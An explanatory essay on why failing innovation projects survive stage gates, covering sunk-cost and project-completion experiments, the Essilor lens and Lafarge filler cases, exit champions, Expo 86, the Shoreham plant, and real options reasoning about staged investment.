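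Only 40 participants took the easy option of splitting the $20 million equally, and leaving them out hardly changed the results, so indifference due to having no money at stake seems unlikely to explain them. A more serious problem is that Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. They argued that this step wasn't part of Staw's hypothesis and that writing might improve people's memory of the details. But writing down reasons could easily strengthen the wish to defend them. Sponsors at real gates have usually written a business case, so Staw's version is closer to their situation in this respect.

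An older study, *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986), also found no escalation under Staw's key condition, in which people see their own choice fail. Some participants cut funding for the division they had chosen, and others split the money about equally. The equal split is hard to interpret, however, because someone who hadn't made the original choice might have given the failing division much less than half.

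FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw. Its researchers preregistered their work, recording their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

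Together, these results make it doubtful that responsibility has a large effect on everyone. The poker results are evidence that it has some effect, and they come from a task with real money and many decisions per person. But a player could win at most 7.80 euros on top of the basic payment, and nobody's career depended on the outcome.

### What innovation managers do

For the first experiment in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) asked 126 managers with authority over new products to imagine sitting on the review committee of a company that makes car sensors. In the scenario, they had recommended a new airbag sensor at two earlier gates, and the company had spent €15.68 million on it. Launching it would cost another €3 million. The sensor was now forecast to miss all three of the company's targets, with an annual profit of €250,000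 against the required €500,000, so recovering the launch cost alone would take twelve years. Even so, 47% of the managers recommended continuing.

In the second experiment, 176 managers reviewed an adhesive they had approved earlier. Its forecast value had fallen from $3 million to $1.17 million, and another company was offering $1.8 million for the technology. Selling was worth $630,000 more than continuing, but 64% recommended continuing.

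Experience and a job in innovation don't prevent such decisions. But Nickel and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the same forecasts but had spent nothing, so we can't tell how many of these managers were influenced by past spending. Some may have distrusted the forecasts or thought the company would learn something useful from a launch.

The experiments compare different kinds of past mistake. In the first, some managers read that they had supported the launch of an earlier brake sensor, which then failed. Others read that they had advised against the launch, and that a competitor then succeeded with a similar product. Managers who had missed the success were more willing to fund the failing airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. In the second experiment, managers made the earlier mistake themselves, and the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

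Nickel and colleagues suspected that regret was the reason. Managers who expected to regret stopping were more inclined to continue, and those who expected to regret continuing were less inclined to. But the type of earlier mistake reliably changed these expectations only among managers with certain motivations. For example, a missed success increased expected regret about stopping only among those most strongly focused on achievement. The link between earlier mistakes and regret therefore needs another test. The simpler finding still matters in practice, because one famous product that a company wrongly killed could make its gatekeepers lenient for years.

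### How much of gate failure can this explain?

Some of what looks like bias in these experiments may be sensible. Baliga and Ely argued that past spending can remind an investor of reasons for investing that she has forgotten. Students who read a one-paragraph scenario have nothing to forget, but they may be applying a habit that works well elsewhere. Arkes and Blumer found that students with an unfinished plane put its chance of success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 among those who hadn't started. The higher estimate may be wishful thinking, or a reasonable guess that a company doesn't spend millions without good reason. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by giving participants all the reasons for the original investment and seeing whether the difference disappears.

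Even if the whole average effect is bias, it would probably account for only a minority of false passes at a bad gate. The invented lenient committee from earlier reviewed 100 projects, 30 of them bad, and approved 83% of the bad ones. If past spending had shifted its judgement by 0.44 standard deviations, removing that shift would still leave it approving about 70% of the bad projects, and false passes would fall from about 25 to 21.

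This calculation is rough. The effect could be larger in a company, where jobs and reputations are at stake, or smaller, because a committee may include people with no attachment to the project. The calculation also leaves out the sponsor's influence on the evidence. If a sponsor who has become too hopeful writes the forecast, an unbiased gatekeeper may approve a bad project because the figures look good. Bias at the moment of decision also can't explain the gate meetings that end without a decision.

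## Why does being nearly finished make stopping harder?

The plane in Arkes and Blumer's scenario was both 90% paid for and 90% complete, so either fact could explain why most students voted to finish it. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, pointed out that several experiments on sunk costs had this flaw, including Garland's own. In 1990 he found that people's willingness to continue rose steadily across five levels of past spending, but the project was also closer to completion at each level.

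In real projects, the amount already spent doesn't always match how close the project is to completion. Conlon and Garland describe a manager with some spare money at the end of the year and two projects that could use it. One has cost $12 million and is half finished after more than two years. The other has cost $200,000 and needs one more month. A manager who wants to rescue past spending will favour the first, and one who wants to get something finished will favour the second. The project completion effect is the tendency to favour continuing a project because it is nearly finished, regardless of how much has been spent.

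### Varying spending and progress separately

In their first experiment, Conlon and Garland asked 582 business students to imagine running a company with a $10 million budget for a material that would hide submarines from sonar. Students read that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, or read nothing about spending. They also read that the project was 10%, 50% or 90% complete, or read nothing about progress. Finally, they learned that a competitor had a product that was either better or worse than theirs. They then gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would approve the next $1 million. The average answers of those who knew both figures were:

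| | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million spent | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| $5 million spent | 58% | 71% | 76% |
| $9 million spent | 61% | 60% | 75% |

Progress made a clear difference, but past spending did not. Most of the difference came near the end, since only the students whose project was 90% complete differed reliably from the others.

The quality of the competitor's product mattered more than either factor. Students' average willingness to continue was 77% when that product was worse than their own and 54% when it was better, so they did take the bad news into account. But being nearly finished made them more willing to continue in both cases. This is hard to explain if people continue mainly to justify a decision that has gone wrong, because half of these students had received good news.

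Conlon and Garland also asked students how likely they were to approve all the money left in the budget. Those who had spent $9 million said 60%, compared with 37% for those who had spent $1 million. Past spending did seem to matter here, but the first group had only $1 million left to approve, while the second had $9 million.

A second experiment, with 226 students, removed this problem. It reused the Arkes and Blumer scenario, with a superior competing product. Some students read that the company had spent $1 million of a $10 million budget and others that it had spent $9 million of an $18 million budget, so $9 million remained either way. The rest read nothing about a budget. The apparent effect of past spending disappeared. When the company had spent $1 million, students put their likelihood of approving the next million at an average of 40% if the project was 10% complete and 59% if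 it was 90% complete. When it had spent $9 million, the figures were 39% and 58%.

The gap between 10% and 90% complete was about 0.5 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, compared with Roth and colleagues' average of 0.44 for sunk costs. Some of that average may be a completion effect if spending and progress rose together in some of the experiments.

Conlon and Garland acknowledge that these scenarios were rather artificial. If a project is 90% complete after using a tenth of its budget, the budget was probably badly wrong. In the second experiment, having made the original investment also had no effect, but students reading a page of text in class probably didn't feel very responsible for it.

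### When finishing is the right decision

The students knew how much the company had spent, but not what finishing would cost or what the product would earn, so we can't tell whether they were making a mistake. Being nearly finished is often a good reason to continue, because there is usually less left to pay.

Suppose a project with a budget of $10 million is now forecast to bring in only $4 million. If finishing it would cost another $9 million, the company should stop, because continuing would lose another $5 million. If finishing would cost only $1 million more, the company should continue, because it would gain $3 million. But if the project will bring in only $0.5 million, the company should stop even with just $1 million left to spend.

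| Still to spend | Project will bring in $4 million | Project will bring in $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Stop: continuing loses $5 million | Stop: continuing loses $8.5 million |
| $1 million | Continue: this gains $3 million | Stop: continuing loses $0.5 million |

A gatekeeper is right to approve the last $1 million for a project that will earn $4 million. The completion effect is a bias when it leads the gatekeeper to approve the same amount for a project that will earn only $0.5 million.

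Conlon and Garland's students may have been doing the first of these. They could reasonably have guessed that a plane 90% complete needed only a fraction of the $9 million left in its budget. Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, adds that people may become more confident that a project will be finished as it nears the end. This would also be a sensible reason to spend more.

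An experiment by Boehne and Paese (2000) provides better evidence of a bias. As Ting describes it, participants considered a project that was either 10% or 90% complete and had a low or high sunk cost. Boehne and Paese also told them the sales price, so they could work out whether finishing would be profitable, and made them accountable for the decision. Participants often recommended completing a project that was almost done even when finishing made no economic sense. The amount already spent had virtually no effect.

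### When finishing replaces profit as the aim

Conlon and Garland explain this as "goal substitution". A company starts a project to make money, but as the work goes on, completing it becomes a goal of its own, and people usually try harder as they get closer to a goal. By the end, the wish to finish may have replaced the wish to make a profit. A forecast of losses then has less influence than it would have had at the start, because it doesn't affect whether the team can finish.

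In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), Garland and Conlon repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Progress again strongly affected whether people intended to invest, and the usual sunk-cost effect didn't appear. The bank managers' results are particularly useful because few sunk-cost experiments have used experienced people. But participants only stated their intentions, which is easier than acting on them with a real budget.

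The pattern is consistent with goal substitution but doesn't prove it. People might instead still care about profit but come to overvalue the project. Ting's experiments gave some support for this explanation. Participants valued a goal more as they got closer to it, and those committed to one course of action also valued the alternatives less.

What would help at a gate depends on which explanation is right. If the gatekeepers have lost sight of profit, showing them the forecast may be enough. If being nearly finished makes a project look more valuable, the sponsor who writes the forecast may have overestimated its earnings too. Conlon and Garland found a hint of this second effect in their first experiment. Students rated the threat from the competitor at 67 out of 100 when their own project was 10% complete, but at 58 when it was 90% complete. In the second experiment, the difference was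 too small to be reliable.

Sunk costs may still matter. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, analysed the decisions of 340 people and argued that sunk costs and the need to complete a project affect decisions both separately and together. Conlon and Garland themselves accept that sunk-cost effects occur. Some evidence also goes against a completion effect. Dredge, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue*, varied progress and the time already invested and found no significant effect of either, although decisions were more closely related to how near the project was to completion than to the time invested.

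Past spending can even make people stop too soon. Ting describes experiments by Heath (1995) in which people seemed to set a budget based on what they expected to earn. They became more willing to quit as their total spending approached that amount. Someone who followed this rule would abandon the $10 million project with $1 million left to spend, because the $9 million already spent is more than the $4 million it will bring in. The company would miss out on the $3 million it could have gained by finishing.

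If the completion effect is separate from the sunk-cost effect, teaching gatekeepers to ignore past spending will not remove it. A sponsor can honestly say that she has written off the $9 million and still argue that stopping so close to the end would be silly. The committee has to ask her what finishing will cost and what it will bring in.

### The "90% complete" problem

The students in these experiments could take the progress figure as fact, but real gatekeepers depend on an estimate, often from the team that wants to continue. Software engineers have long joked about programs that are "90% complete" for half of their development. The remaining work includes getting the parts to run together and finding the faults, and it is hard to estimate in advance how long this will take.

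Progress figures are particularly misleading if a firm calculates them from spending. A project that has used $9 million of a $10 million budget will then appear 90% complete however much work remains. Gatekeepers can't separate money spent from progress made, which is the same confound that Conlon and Garland removed.

*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* found that sunk costs had a larger effect on decisions about IT projects than on decisions about other projects. One possible reason is that unfinished software is hard to inspect, so people treat the money spent as a sign of progress. This would fit Ting's argument that sunk costs encourage people to continue mainly when they have no direct information about how close they are to finishing.

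Underestimating the remaining cost at just a few gates can lead a company to finish a project that loses money. Suppose a program will bring in $4 million, and the team says it needs $1 million more when it really needs $6 million. The gatekeepers approve $1 million. At the next gate, the team again says it needs $1 million, when the true figure is $5 million, and the gatekeepers approve another $1 million. They should have stopped the project at both gates. At the third gate, the true remaining cost is $4 million, which equals what the program will bring in. After that, the company gains by finishing, even though it will have spent $6 million in total to earn $4 million.

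Gatekeepers have their best chance to catch this at the second gate, when the team asks for the same final $1 million again. They can compare each estimate of the remaining cost with the previous one, and count only tested work as progress. If the last $1 million bought much less progress than the team promised, the next estimate should be higher.

### Fewer kills at the last gate

Because the remaining cost usually falls as a project advances, even a rational gatekeeper will stop fewer projects at the last gate than at earlier ones. Suppose a firm's projects are equally likely to bring in any amount from nothing to $20 million, and that this range is the same at every gate. A gatekeeper who stops every project that will bring in less than its remaining cost will stop 45% of them with $9 million left to spend, 25% with $5 million left, and 5% with $1 million left. If earlier gates have already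 removed some of the weakest projects, the last figure will be even lower.

Now suppose the gatekeeper at the last gate wants to see projects finished, and so treats finishing as worth an extra $0.5 million. He will kill only projects that will earn less than $0.5 million, so his kill rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. Half the projects he should have stopped get through, but each loses at most another $0.5 million. Over a hundred projects, these losses total about $0.6 million on average. If the budget includes every cost, a bias towards finishing does little financial harm at the last gate.

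A bias towards finishing can do much more harm if finishing brings costs that the budget omits, such as repairs, customer support, refunds or harm to people outside the company. Suppose these add $3 million to each project, so that the true cost of going ahead is $4 million. The gatekeeper should now kill 20% of projects. If he ignores the extra costs and also wants to finish, he will still kill only 2.5%, and will lose an average of about $31 million per hundred projects. He would lose about $22 million of this by ignoring the extra costs, even if he had no bias towards finishing.

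The criteria for the last gate should therefore include what happens after completion, as well as the money needed to finish. Conlon and Garland also recommend that managers examine other uses for the funds and know at each stage what withdrawing would cost and what they could recover by selling the project's assets. These figures won't always favour stopping, since a large cancellation fee is a reason to continue.

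Gatekeepers also need the team to report bad news, and the team may be less willing to do so near the end. *The critical point*, a paper published by the Project Management Institute, cites a suggestion by Jensen and colleagues (2011) that decision-makers increasingly conceal negative information as a project nears completion.

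## How does a whole organisation come to believe in a doomed project?

Most of the experiments so far tested individuals. In a large company, a failing project has to survive several rounds of decisions by managers in different departments, many of whom had no part in starting it. In *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (2003), the French management researcher Isabelle Royer attributes this survival to collective belief, meaning that most people in the company sincerely believe the project will succeed. She spent two years studying two failed innovations through company documents and the accounts of people involved, and found this belief in both companies. She didn't find bureaucratic inertia, or sponsors trying to justify their first recommendation.

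### Essilor's lens

Essilor, the world's largest maker of corrective lenses, had been working since 1974 on a light, scratch-resistant material made of glass and plastic. In 1979 a researcher said he could make a lens from it, and the head of research had a test lens two days later. The chief executive helped choose the managers who would oversee the project. Many of them had worked together on Varilux, Essilor's very successful progressive lens.

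The director of research and manufacturing asked whether the product was viable, but colleagues ignored him because they thought he doubted everything. Essilor did no early market research. It forecast sales of 40 million lenses a year by 1985, based on its other products, and approved development in April 1980. The bad news began five months later:

| Date | Warning | Essilor's response |
|---|---|---|
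| September 1980 | The glass supplier struggled to pass a US safety test for breakage, which cut the 1985 forecast to 10 million | Continued development |
| January 1981 | Lenses tended to break when fitted into frames | Built the production plant |
| Before launch | Production cost twice the forecast, making the lens up to six times as expensive as a normal one | Launched in June 1982 |
| End of 1982 | Sales of 20,000 against a forecast of 200,000, and the layers of the lens came apart | Developed a second version |
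| 1985 | The layers still came apart, and sales fell below 15,000 a year | Developed a third version |
| 1987 | Opticians still had trouble fitting the lens | Launched the third version |

Essilor had told its researchers to solve the fitting problem before it committed to a third version. After a year they hadn't, but the head of research argued that the layers, at least, no longer came apart, and the company went ahead. It sold 50,000 lenses in 1988.

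Some managers at Essilor blamed the poor sales on the separating layers, which the company was about to fix, although most of the market didn't know about that problem. Others remembered that Varilux had also sold slowly at first.

### Lafarge's factory

Lafarge, the largest producer of building materials, wanted to sell gypsum crystals as a paper filler, a mineral that papermakers add to make paper more opaque or change its texture. A paper company, Aussedat Rey, helped test the filler. It clogged some machines and was too dilute, which made it expensive to use. A production trial in December 1987 went well technically, but Aussedat Rey still wanted a more concentrated version.

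Optimism at Lafarge grew, and unofficial forecasts of annual sales rose from 400 million francs to a billion. Yet by the company's own projections, the filler would probably not be profitable unless Lafarge also sold crystals for paint and plastics, and both of those products were still at the laboratory stage.

In late 1988, senior managers gave the project a conditional pass, approving money for a factory provided that the team first verified the manufacturing process, the quality of the product and its acceptance by customers. The concentrated version then failed a test, and Aussedat Rey kept postponing further trials. After a presentation by the project team, the senior managers waived the conditions and released the money anyway. The factory opened in September 1990 and stood idle because Lafarge had nothing ready to make in it. A few weeks later, at a company meeting, its creators presented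 the filler as a model of in-house research.

### How the belief spread

Senior managers at both companies picked people who already believed in the project. The two early critics joined by accident. Essilor's critic was the plant manager's boss, and Lafarge had hired its critic for another job. Some of Essilor's team had been friends for twenty years, which made strong criticism awkward.

People also supported the projects for reasons unrelated to the sales forecast. At Essilor, some hoped the lens would save jobs in glass-lens factories. Some executives hoped it would unite a company formed by merging a glass-lens maker with a plastic-lens maker. Lafarge had usually grown by buying other firms and wanted to prove it could grow through its own research.

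As enthusiasm grew, Essilor made its tests easier. It shortened a durability test from two years to six months to keep to its schedule, and didn't define how scratch-resistant the lens should be until 1990, eight years after launch. Ronald Klingebiel's article *Research: How to Get Better at Killing Bad Projects*, summarised in a 2021 newsletter, reports that even big companies with well-established gates fudge their requirements to let struggling projects through. They are especially tempted to fudge requirements about future users, which are vaguer than technical ones.

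Doubters then stopped speaking up. Colleagues repeatedly reminded Lafarge's critic that he had no experience of industrial products, until he gave up asking questions and eventually resigned. One Essilor manager began to have doubts after the failed launch in 1982 but kept them to himself because everyone else seemed sure, and he soon forgot them. *Stop Doubling Down on Your Failing Strategy* describes the general pattern, known as pluralistic ignorance, in which each doubter thinks he is the only one and says nothing, and the others take his silence for agreement.

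Finally, people treated one another's support as evidence. Two members of the Lafarge project admitted to Royer that they couldn't judge the product and had taken a sponsor's word for it. A simple calculation shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a project has an even chance of being sound, and a department that examines it reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. If five departments examine it independently and all approve, the odds that it is sound are

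(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

or about 99%. If only the first department examines it and the other four trust the first, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, and the probability is still 70%. The gatekeepers see five approvals in both cases.

In a 2013 mathematical model, the economist Roland Bénabou suggested another reason denial spreads. People in the model dislike expecting a bad future, so they are tempted to ignore bad news even though this leads to worse decisions. If my colleagues ignore the news and keep spending on a project that will harm us all, my prospects get worse, so the truth is more painful to accept and I have more reason to ignore it too. Denial is less likely to spread if their persistence would still do me some good, because the truth is then easier to face. Royer's interviews don't test this theory, but one Essilor manager's memory of a setback is consistent with it.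 He said the team hadn't dared to ask whether to stop because it would have been too hard.

### When politics keeps a project going

Not everyone has to believe in a project for it to continue. In *Expo 86*, Ross and Staw (1986) studied British Columbia's decision to host a world's fair in Vancouver. The projected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to over $300 million in 1985, but the provincial government never abandoned its plans.

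*The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, summarises Ross and Staw's argument that the reasons for continuing with the fair changed over time. At first it looked like a good investment for a province in recession. As the forecasts worsened, the premier, William Bennett, defended it so publicly that he might have lost office if he had withdrawn. By the end, interest groups, the cost of cancelling and broader aims for the region kept it going. Bennett would then have found the fair very hard to stop, even if he had privately changed his mind.

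It is less clear that the fair was a mistake. Bennett told Radzicki and colleagues that its purposes included tourism, foreign trade and developing the site, so he had never judged it by ticket revenue alone. A politician has an obvious motive to say this afterwards. But Donohue (2006), in *A theoretical evaluation and empirical investigation*, also cites studies that counted the costs and benefits to society and concluded that the fair had achieved its urban development aims.

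Donohue found that the planners of Australia's Expo 88 knew it would probably lose money, but public promises had made it politically necessary to aim for a profit. The organisers then took costly and deceptive measures to make it look profitable. A gatekeeper who relied on the resulting accounts would have been checking the fair against an aim that its main backers didn't really hold.

The Shoreham nuclear plant in New York State is a clearer failure. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced it in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. By 1977, when the plant should have been ready, the estimate had passed $1 billion. A consumer advocate quoted by News 12 recalled that LILCO constantly asked for higher electricity rates to pay for construction. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) reports that the cost eventually exceeded $5 billion.

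LILCO finished the Shoreham plant but never used it to supply customers. Opponents, including Governor Mario Cuomo, argued that 1.3 million people could not safely evacuate Long Island after an accident. The sociologists Clarke and Perrow use Shoreham to argue that organisations write unrealistic plans partly to convince themselves that a complex system is manageable.

LILCO gave up the plant only after the state made it riskier to continue and less costly to stop. In 1988, Time reported, New York prepared a $7.8 billion bid to take over the whole company unless it sold Shoreham. The price for the plant was one dollar, but the state also offered guaranteed rate increases of at least 5% a year for at least three years. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the governor's office also expected LILCO to get a large tax write-off, and the company hoped to refinance $2 billion of debt at lower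 interest.

That deal failed in the state legislature because Long Island's representatives objected to higher rates. The two sides reached another in 1989, which the Los Angeles Times (1989) said included no rate increase. But the New York State Comptroller later concluded that the settlement had made LILCO's customers pay for the company's return to financial health.

LILCO would probably not have stopped any earlier if it had heard better arguments about sunk costs. It still owed about $2.5 billion for construction, and without a settlement, running the plant might have been the only way to recover that money. Continuing could therefore make sense for the company even when it was bad for Long Island.

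Ross and Staw found support at Shoreham for their theory that the causes of escalation change over time. *Escalation of commitment behaviour* (Rice, 2010) notes that the case didn't completely fit their model and raised doubts about whether any model can predict the order in which causes take effect. Expo 86 and Shoreham show that political and financial pressures can outlast the original enthusiasm, but two cases can't establish a usual order.

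### The exit champion

At Essilor, retirements and a reorganisation brought four new managers to the project in 1989. One of them, the new head of research, reviewed the lens and recommended abandoning it. Sales were low, the lens still hadn't passed the US test, and developing a full range of products could double what the company had already spent. Senior managers refused but ordered a thorough evaluation. It found that the lens made no profit and would sell at most 1.5 million a year even if Essilor solved every quality problem. Essilor stopped the research in September 1990, after spending 300 million francs (more than $50 million).

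Lafarge's project ended in a similar way. A sponsor left because of ill health, and his replacement set up a team to assess the project. The team reported in April 1991 that the filler alone would not be profitable and that other products would need two more years and 30 million francs before pilot tests. The new director recommended stopping everything. Senior managers stopped only the filler at first, then ended the rest later that year after a disappointing test of a paper coating. Lafarge sold the factory in early 1992. The project had cost 150 million francs, almost $30 million, over seven years.

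Royer calls these two managers exit champions. Unlike a devil's advocate, who can argue against a project without believing the argument or gathering evidence, an exit champion investigates whether the project works. If the evidence shows that it doesn't, the exit champion keeps pressing for a decision, as both managers had to after their first attempts failed.

An exit champion must be directly involved in the project, because believers can easily dismiss an outsider as ignorant or jealous. The champion also needs a good reputation. Both exit champions had worked at their companies for years and had allies at several levels, unlike the early critics. Finally, the champion needs clear criteria for judging new evidence. Where none exist, Royer says, the champion must first agree on them with the believers.

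Exit champions get little personal reward. Colleagues described the two managers as villains or destroyers of dreams. An exit champion becomes unpopular immediately, even if he is right, while a sponsor who is wrong may not find out for years.

The exit champions Royer described took on the role themselves. Copenhagen Business School reports that she recommends appointing people to it, with authority to collect concerns and halt projects. Appointing them would make the role less dependent on luck, but could also make exit champions look like executioners sent by senior management, an impression Royer warned companies to avoid.

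The evidence that exit champions work is thin. Team members at both companies said their projects would probably have continued for months or years without the exit champions. But both champions were new to their projects, so the projects may have stopped because they had a fresh decision-maker. Both also arrived as evidence of failure was mounting, and Royer had no comparison group of similar projects without an exit champion. Knockaert and Grima still describe the role as under-explored in *Arrêter un projet d'innovation*.

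A sponsor can sometimes end his own project. Stewart Butterfield, later the chief executive of the software company Slack, shut down his online game, Glitch, after concluding that it didn't justify more money. EDHEC's *Think differently* presents this as a model of early exit. People probably remember his decision because Slack did well afterwards, and they are less likely to hear of founders who gave up a good product too soon.

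### Successful projects also have believers

Royer's cases have a similar selection problem. She chose two projects because they had failed, so we can't learn from them how often collective belief misleads a company. If collective belief were present in 80% of failed innovations and 80% of successful ones, the failures would give us no reason to distrust it. Staw (1981) himself asked whether escalation is a real error or a label people attach to decisions after they turn out badly.

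Essilor had launched Varilux without market research too, and early sales were slow, but the company was right to persist. A gatekeeper who killed every project with enthusiastic managers and poor first-year sales would have killed Varilux. Royer accepts that a new project needs conviction, because there is usually little evidence for it at the start.

But Varilux was a poor guide to the later lens. Its early customers had needed time to get used to progressive lenses, but more time could not stop the new lens from breaking in the frame. The managers could have noticed this difference in 1982, without knowing how the project would end.

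Lafarge's decision to build the factory was a false pass even on the evidence available at the time. The company released the money when at least two of its own three conditions, quality and acceptance by customers, were far from met. It expected the filler to be unprofitable by itself, and its other products were still in the laboratory. Waiting for the tests to finish would have delayed the launch, but the company had no product ready to launch.

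## Does investing in stages make it easier to stop?

Essilor and Lafarge both invested in stages, so each had several chances to stop. Economists value such chances using a theory borrowed from the stock market. An investor who buys a share option pays a small sum for the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a fixed date. If the share rises above that price, she uses the option. Otherwise, she lets the option expire and loses only what she paid for it. *Real options theory in strategic management* defines an option as the right, but not the obligation, to take a specified action later at a specified cost. A "real" option is such a right over a factory, a research project or another business investment.

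A project with gates seems to fit the theory well. Paying for the first stage buys information and the right to pay for the next one. The right to stop and avoid the remaining cost is called an abandonment option.

### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a company can research a new product for $20 million and then develop and launch it for another $100 million. There is a 40% chance that the product will be worth $200 million and a 60% chance that it will be worth only $40 million. The research will reveal which. If the company commits to both stages at the start, its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

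0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 40 − 120 = −16

and it should turn the project down. But the company could instead wait for the research results before deciding on the second stage. After good news, it would spend $100 million to get $200 million. After bad news, it would lose another $60 million by going on, so it would stop. The plan is then worth

−20 + 0.4 × (200 − 100) = +20

Being able to stop adds $36 million to the project's expected value, because it gives the company a 60% chance of avoiding a $60 million loss. The company now has a good reason to start the project.

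This assumes that the company always stops after bad news. If it stops only with probability q, the plan is worth

20 − 36(1 − q)

| Chance of stopping after bad news (q) | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| 100% | +$20 million |
| 75% | +$11 million |
| 44% | about zero |
| 17% | −$10 million |
| 0% | −$16 million |

The hypothetical lenient committee described earlier killed 17% of the bad projects it saw. Its members could calculate that this project was worth $20 million, approve it in good faith, and lose $10 million on average. Staging can therefore justify starting a project that the company will probably not stop if it turns out to be bad. A company can avoid this by estimating q from what it has done after bad news in the past.

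The danger is greater for uncertain projects. If the good product would be worth $260 million and the bad one nothing, committing to both stages would still lose $16 million on average, but the plan with a right to stop would now appear to be worth $44 million. A company that compares projects this way will favour the most uncertain ones, whose value depends most on its willingness to stop.

### When the goal can move

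Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies often lack the conditions that make a share option easy to abandon. An investor who holds an option can't improve the share, and she can see what it is worth from its market price. But a project team can change what it is testing. If a material fails, the team can try another, and if hospitals won't buy the product, it can approach vets.

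Adner and Levinthal call the resulting problem the "impossibility of proving failure". A successful test shows that a product can work, but a failed one shows only that the team didn't succeed with that design, in that market, with the time and money it had. Someone can always propose another version, as Essilor's researchers did twice, and nobody can prove that it would fail too.

Most projects also have no expiry date. A longer life makes an option look more valuable on paper, because there is more time for good news, but it also gives managers more time to negotiate over what counts as failure. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that starts a research project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to continue it.

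Adner and Levinthal add that people at different levels of a company have different stakes. An executive with many projects "holds" each option and loses little if one of them ends. The manager of a single project is in the position of "being the option". Her career may depend on it, and she may not know what else the company could do with the money. Managers at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving. A kill rate calculated from the firm's meeting minutes might have wrongly included those projects.

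To make projects easier to stop, Adner and Levinthal propose restricting a project team in advance to certain markets, technical approaches and deadlines. They accept that the team may then discover something valuable that the restrictions prevent it from using. They therefore think real options theory suits a foreign factory or a licence better than a new technology with many possible uses.

That price depends on how good the alternatives are. In the example, suppose that after bad news the team can look for another market at $20 million per attempt. If it finds one, the product will be worth $200 million, a gain of $100 million after development costs. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, it gains $10 million on average, and letting the team continue until it succeeds raises the plan's value from $20 million to $40 million. If the chance is only 10%, each attempt loses $10 million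 on average, and the same policy lowers the plan's value to −$40 million, which is worse than committing to both stages at the start.

The team will probably believe the chance is nearer 30%. The gatekeepers have little evidence to contradict that estimate, although each failed attempt is some reason to expect less from the next.

### Is the theory at fault, or the management?

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, since a company can also enlarge, shrink, delay or redirect a project. A company that sets its stopping criteria at the start does so when it knows least. They imagine an expedition that goes up a river in search of gold and finds it closer to the coast than expected, so the company builds a railway instead of relying on boats. Criteria written before the voyage would not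 have allowed for the railway.

McGrath and colleagues blame poor management, not options reasoning, when companies fail to stop. They argue that failures such as the Iridium satellite-phone project and London's Millennium Dome happened largely because nobody applied that reasoning with discipline. A disciplined company would keep spending low until it had resolved the main uncertainties, and would reassess the project at each milestone.

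Their own example comes from 2001, when McGrath advised a team at a large organisation that wanted to offer services over Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. The team had planned a large, irreversible investment in equipment for public places, assuming that millions of people would have suitable devices within three years. It switched to small markets where customers would pay for a solution that already worked. The organisation later closed the separate venture and made the work part of an existing business. McGrath and colleagues say the low spending made this change of direction easier. That is plausible and a good argument for small first stages, but it is one case, from an adviser to the project, and it doesn't show that the organisation could have stopped once the project had become expensive.

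In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, a reply to their critics, Adner and Levinthal (2004) object that those critics treat abandonment as a simple matter of implementation and ignore what a company gives up to make it efficient. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) are more hopeful in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggesting that because companies suffer when they ignore staged investments, they invent rules of thumb to counter their biases. If so, they do it slowly, since Cooper and Edgett found many firms still using gate meetings only for updates.

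Both sides agree that changing direction can be worthwhile and that companies often persist too long. Adner and Levinthal have the stronger case on when to start a project. Better management might raise q from 17% to 75%, but until it does, a company that assumes q is 100% will approve projects that lose money.

### Can options thinking itself cause escalation?

Real options theory could encourage escalation, because a sponsor who can no longer promise a profit may say that stopping would throw away valuable options. Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, largely rejects this worry for ordinary companies, arguing that escalation is likely mainly in organizations that are regulated or don't aim for profit. Zardkoohi also argues against rigid deadlines when returns are volatile, because a company then needs to be free to choose when to use its options.

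Expo 86 and the Shoreham plant fit this view, since Expo 86 was a government project and Shoreham belonged to a regulated electricity company. But Essilor and Lafarge, both ordinary profit-seeking companies, also escalated.

Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006) examine whether managers sometimes keep funding a troubled software project as a rational response to the real options it contains. For example, a company might be able to reuse the code in another product. But almost every project leaves behind something that might be useful one day. Gatekeepers can separate serious claims from vague ones by asking the sponsor what the company could do later, what it would cost, and when it will be clear whether it is worth doing.

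### What venture capitalists do

Venture capital should be a favourable test of whether staging makes it easier to stop. A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, and buys stakes in young companies. It invests in rounds and can decline to join the next one. The decision-makers are experienced and earn more if they choose well.

In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) combined a qualitative study of how venture capital firms make decisions with an analysis of US venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004. Firms became less likely to terminate an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns declined from round to round.

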